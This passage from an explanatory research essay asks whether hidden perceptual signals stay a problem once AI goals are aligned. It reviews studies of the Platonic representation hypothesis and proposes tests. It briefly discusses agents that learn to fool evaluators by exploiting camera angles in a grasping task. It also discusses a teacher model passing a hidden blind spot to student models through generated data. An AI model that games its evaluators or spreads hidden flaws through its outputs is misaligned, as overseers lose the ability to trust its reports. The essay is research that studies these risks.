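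If a model carries a signal it has not detected, it can therefore only warn that one may exist. This is the strongest argument that a separate problem would remain after goals are aligned, because it does not depend on a bad goal or a badly chosen reward. It is much less clear how much harm such signals would do among well-aligned systems.

### Whether the gap will close by itself

A third view is that the gap is temporary because capable systems will eventually represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed this convergence in 2024 as the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises the main evidence: as models improve at their tasks, their representations become more similar, even when the models differ in design and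 training data. One explanation is that the models are all learning the structure of the same world.

Researchers can measure how similar two models are by taking 1,000 pictures and listing the ten that each model places closest to a given picture. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenged the original results by correcting these scores for chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the correction removed most of the upward trend in the overall measures, but the trend in shared neighbours remained.

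Even that trend depends on how researchers measure it. Another group found that agreement about neighbours collapses in larger collections of pictures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the collapse to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 pictures but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so agreement in the larger collection requires much finer distinctions.

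*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that the similarity has practical value. It trained networks with different vision systems to predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks. After a simple conversion, parts of some networks could work with parts of others and still support planning. However, networks built on ResNet, an older design, did not converge with the rest.

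Training does not always make models more alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.612, lower than the 0.864 for models with random weights. Much of the similarity therefore came from their shared design. The models also represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that two models can have similar internal structures without those structures standing for the same things.

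Convergence would help oversight only if models converged with people, not just with one another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from the hypothesis: if brains share the same ideal representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain recordings better. Qian and colleagues found a link between higher accuracy and a poorer match with monkeys, which suggests the opposite. If models converged only with one another, the problem could get worse, because a perturbation made for one model would be more likely to fool the rest.

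Tests on ordinary photographs are also weak evidence about altered ones. A model and a person could agree perfectly about which photographs are alike and still disagree about a picture of a vase with faint speckle added, because the test included no such picture. The hypothesis may well be right about the broad structure of what models learn, but the existing evidence gives no reason to expect hidden signals to disappear.

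### Where the views really part

Some of the dispute comes from using "aligned" both for systems that developers are still training and for systems whose goals are already right. Perception clearly matters during training, as the robot hand showed. For systems whose goals are already right, the disagreement is over four points that experiments could test.

A system with good aims might still spread harm through hidden signals. Researchers could test this by giving a teacher model a blind spot, such as failing to notice one kind of road sign, without changing its aims. They could then train student models on lists of numbers the teacher generated and test them for the same blind spot. If the students acquired it, aligning the teacher's goals would not be enough to make its data safe.

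The views also differ on how much a willing model could disclose. Researchers could train a model by rewarding it for reporting anything unusual that affects its reading of a picture, then test it on a mix of unaltered pictures and pictures with kinds of perturbation that were not in its training. A high detection rate with few false alarms would support the view that relies on disclosure. If the model confidently described the scene the attacker wanted it to see, its good intentions would not have helped.

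The grasping task could help answer whether instruments can keep up with capable systems. A simulator records whether the hand really holds the object, so researchers could compare that record with the evaluators' approval while training increasingly strong agents. If a few extra cameras kept the two in agreement, ARC's worry would look less pressing. If each stronger agent found a new angle from which to fool the evaluators, adding sensors would not be a lasting solution.

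If the gap is temporary, fooling a model should eventually become as hard as fooling a person. Researchers could test this by finding, for each new generation of models, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer and the smallest that changes most people's answers to the same picture. They would have to use models that had not been trained on adversarial images, so that any improvement came from general capability. If the two sizes moved steadily closer together, that would be real evidence that the gap is temporary.
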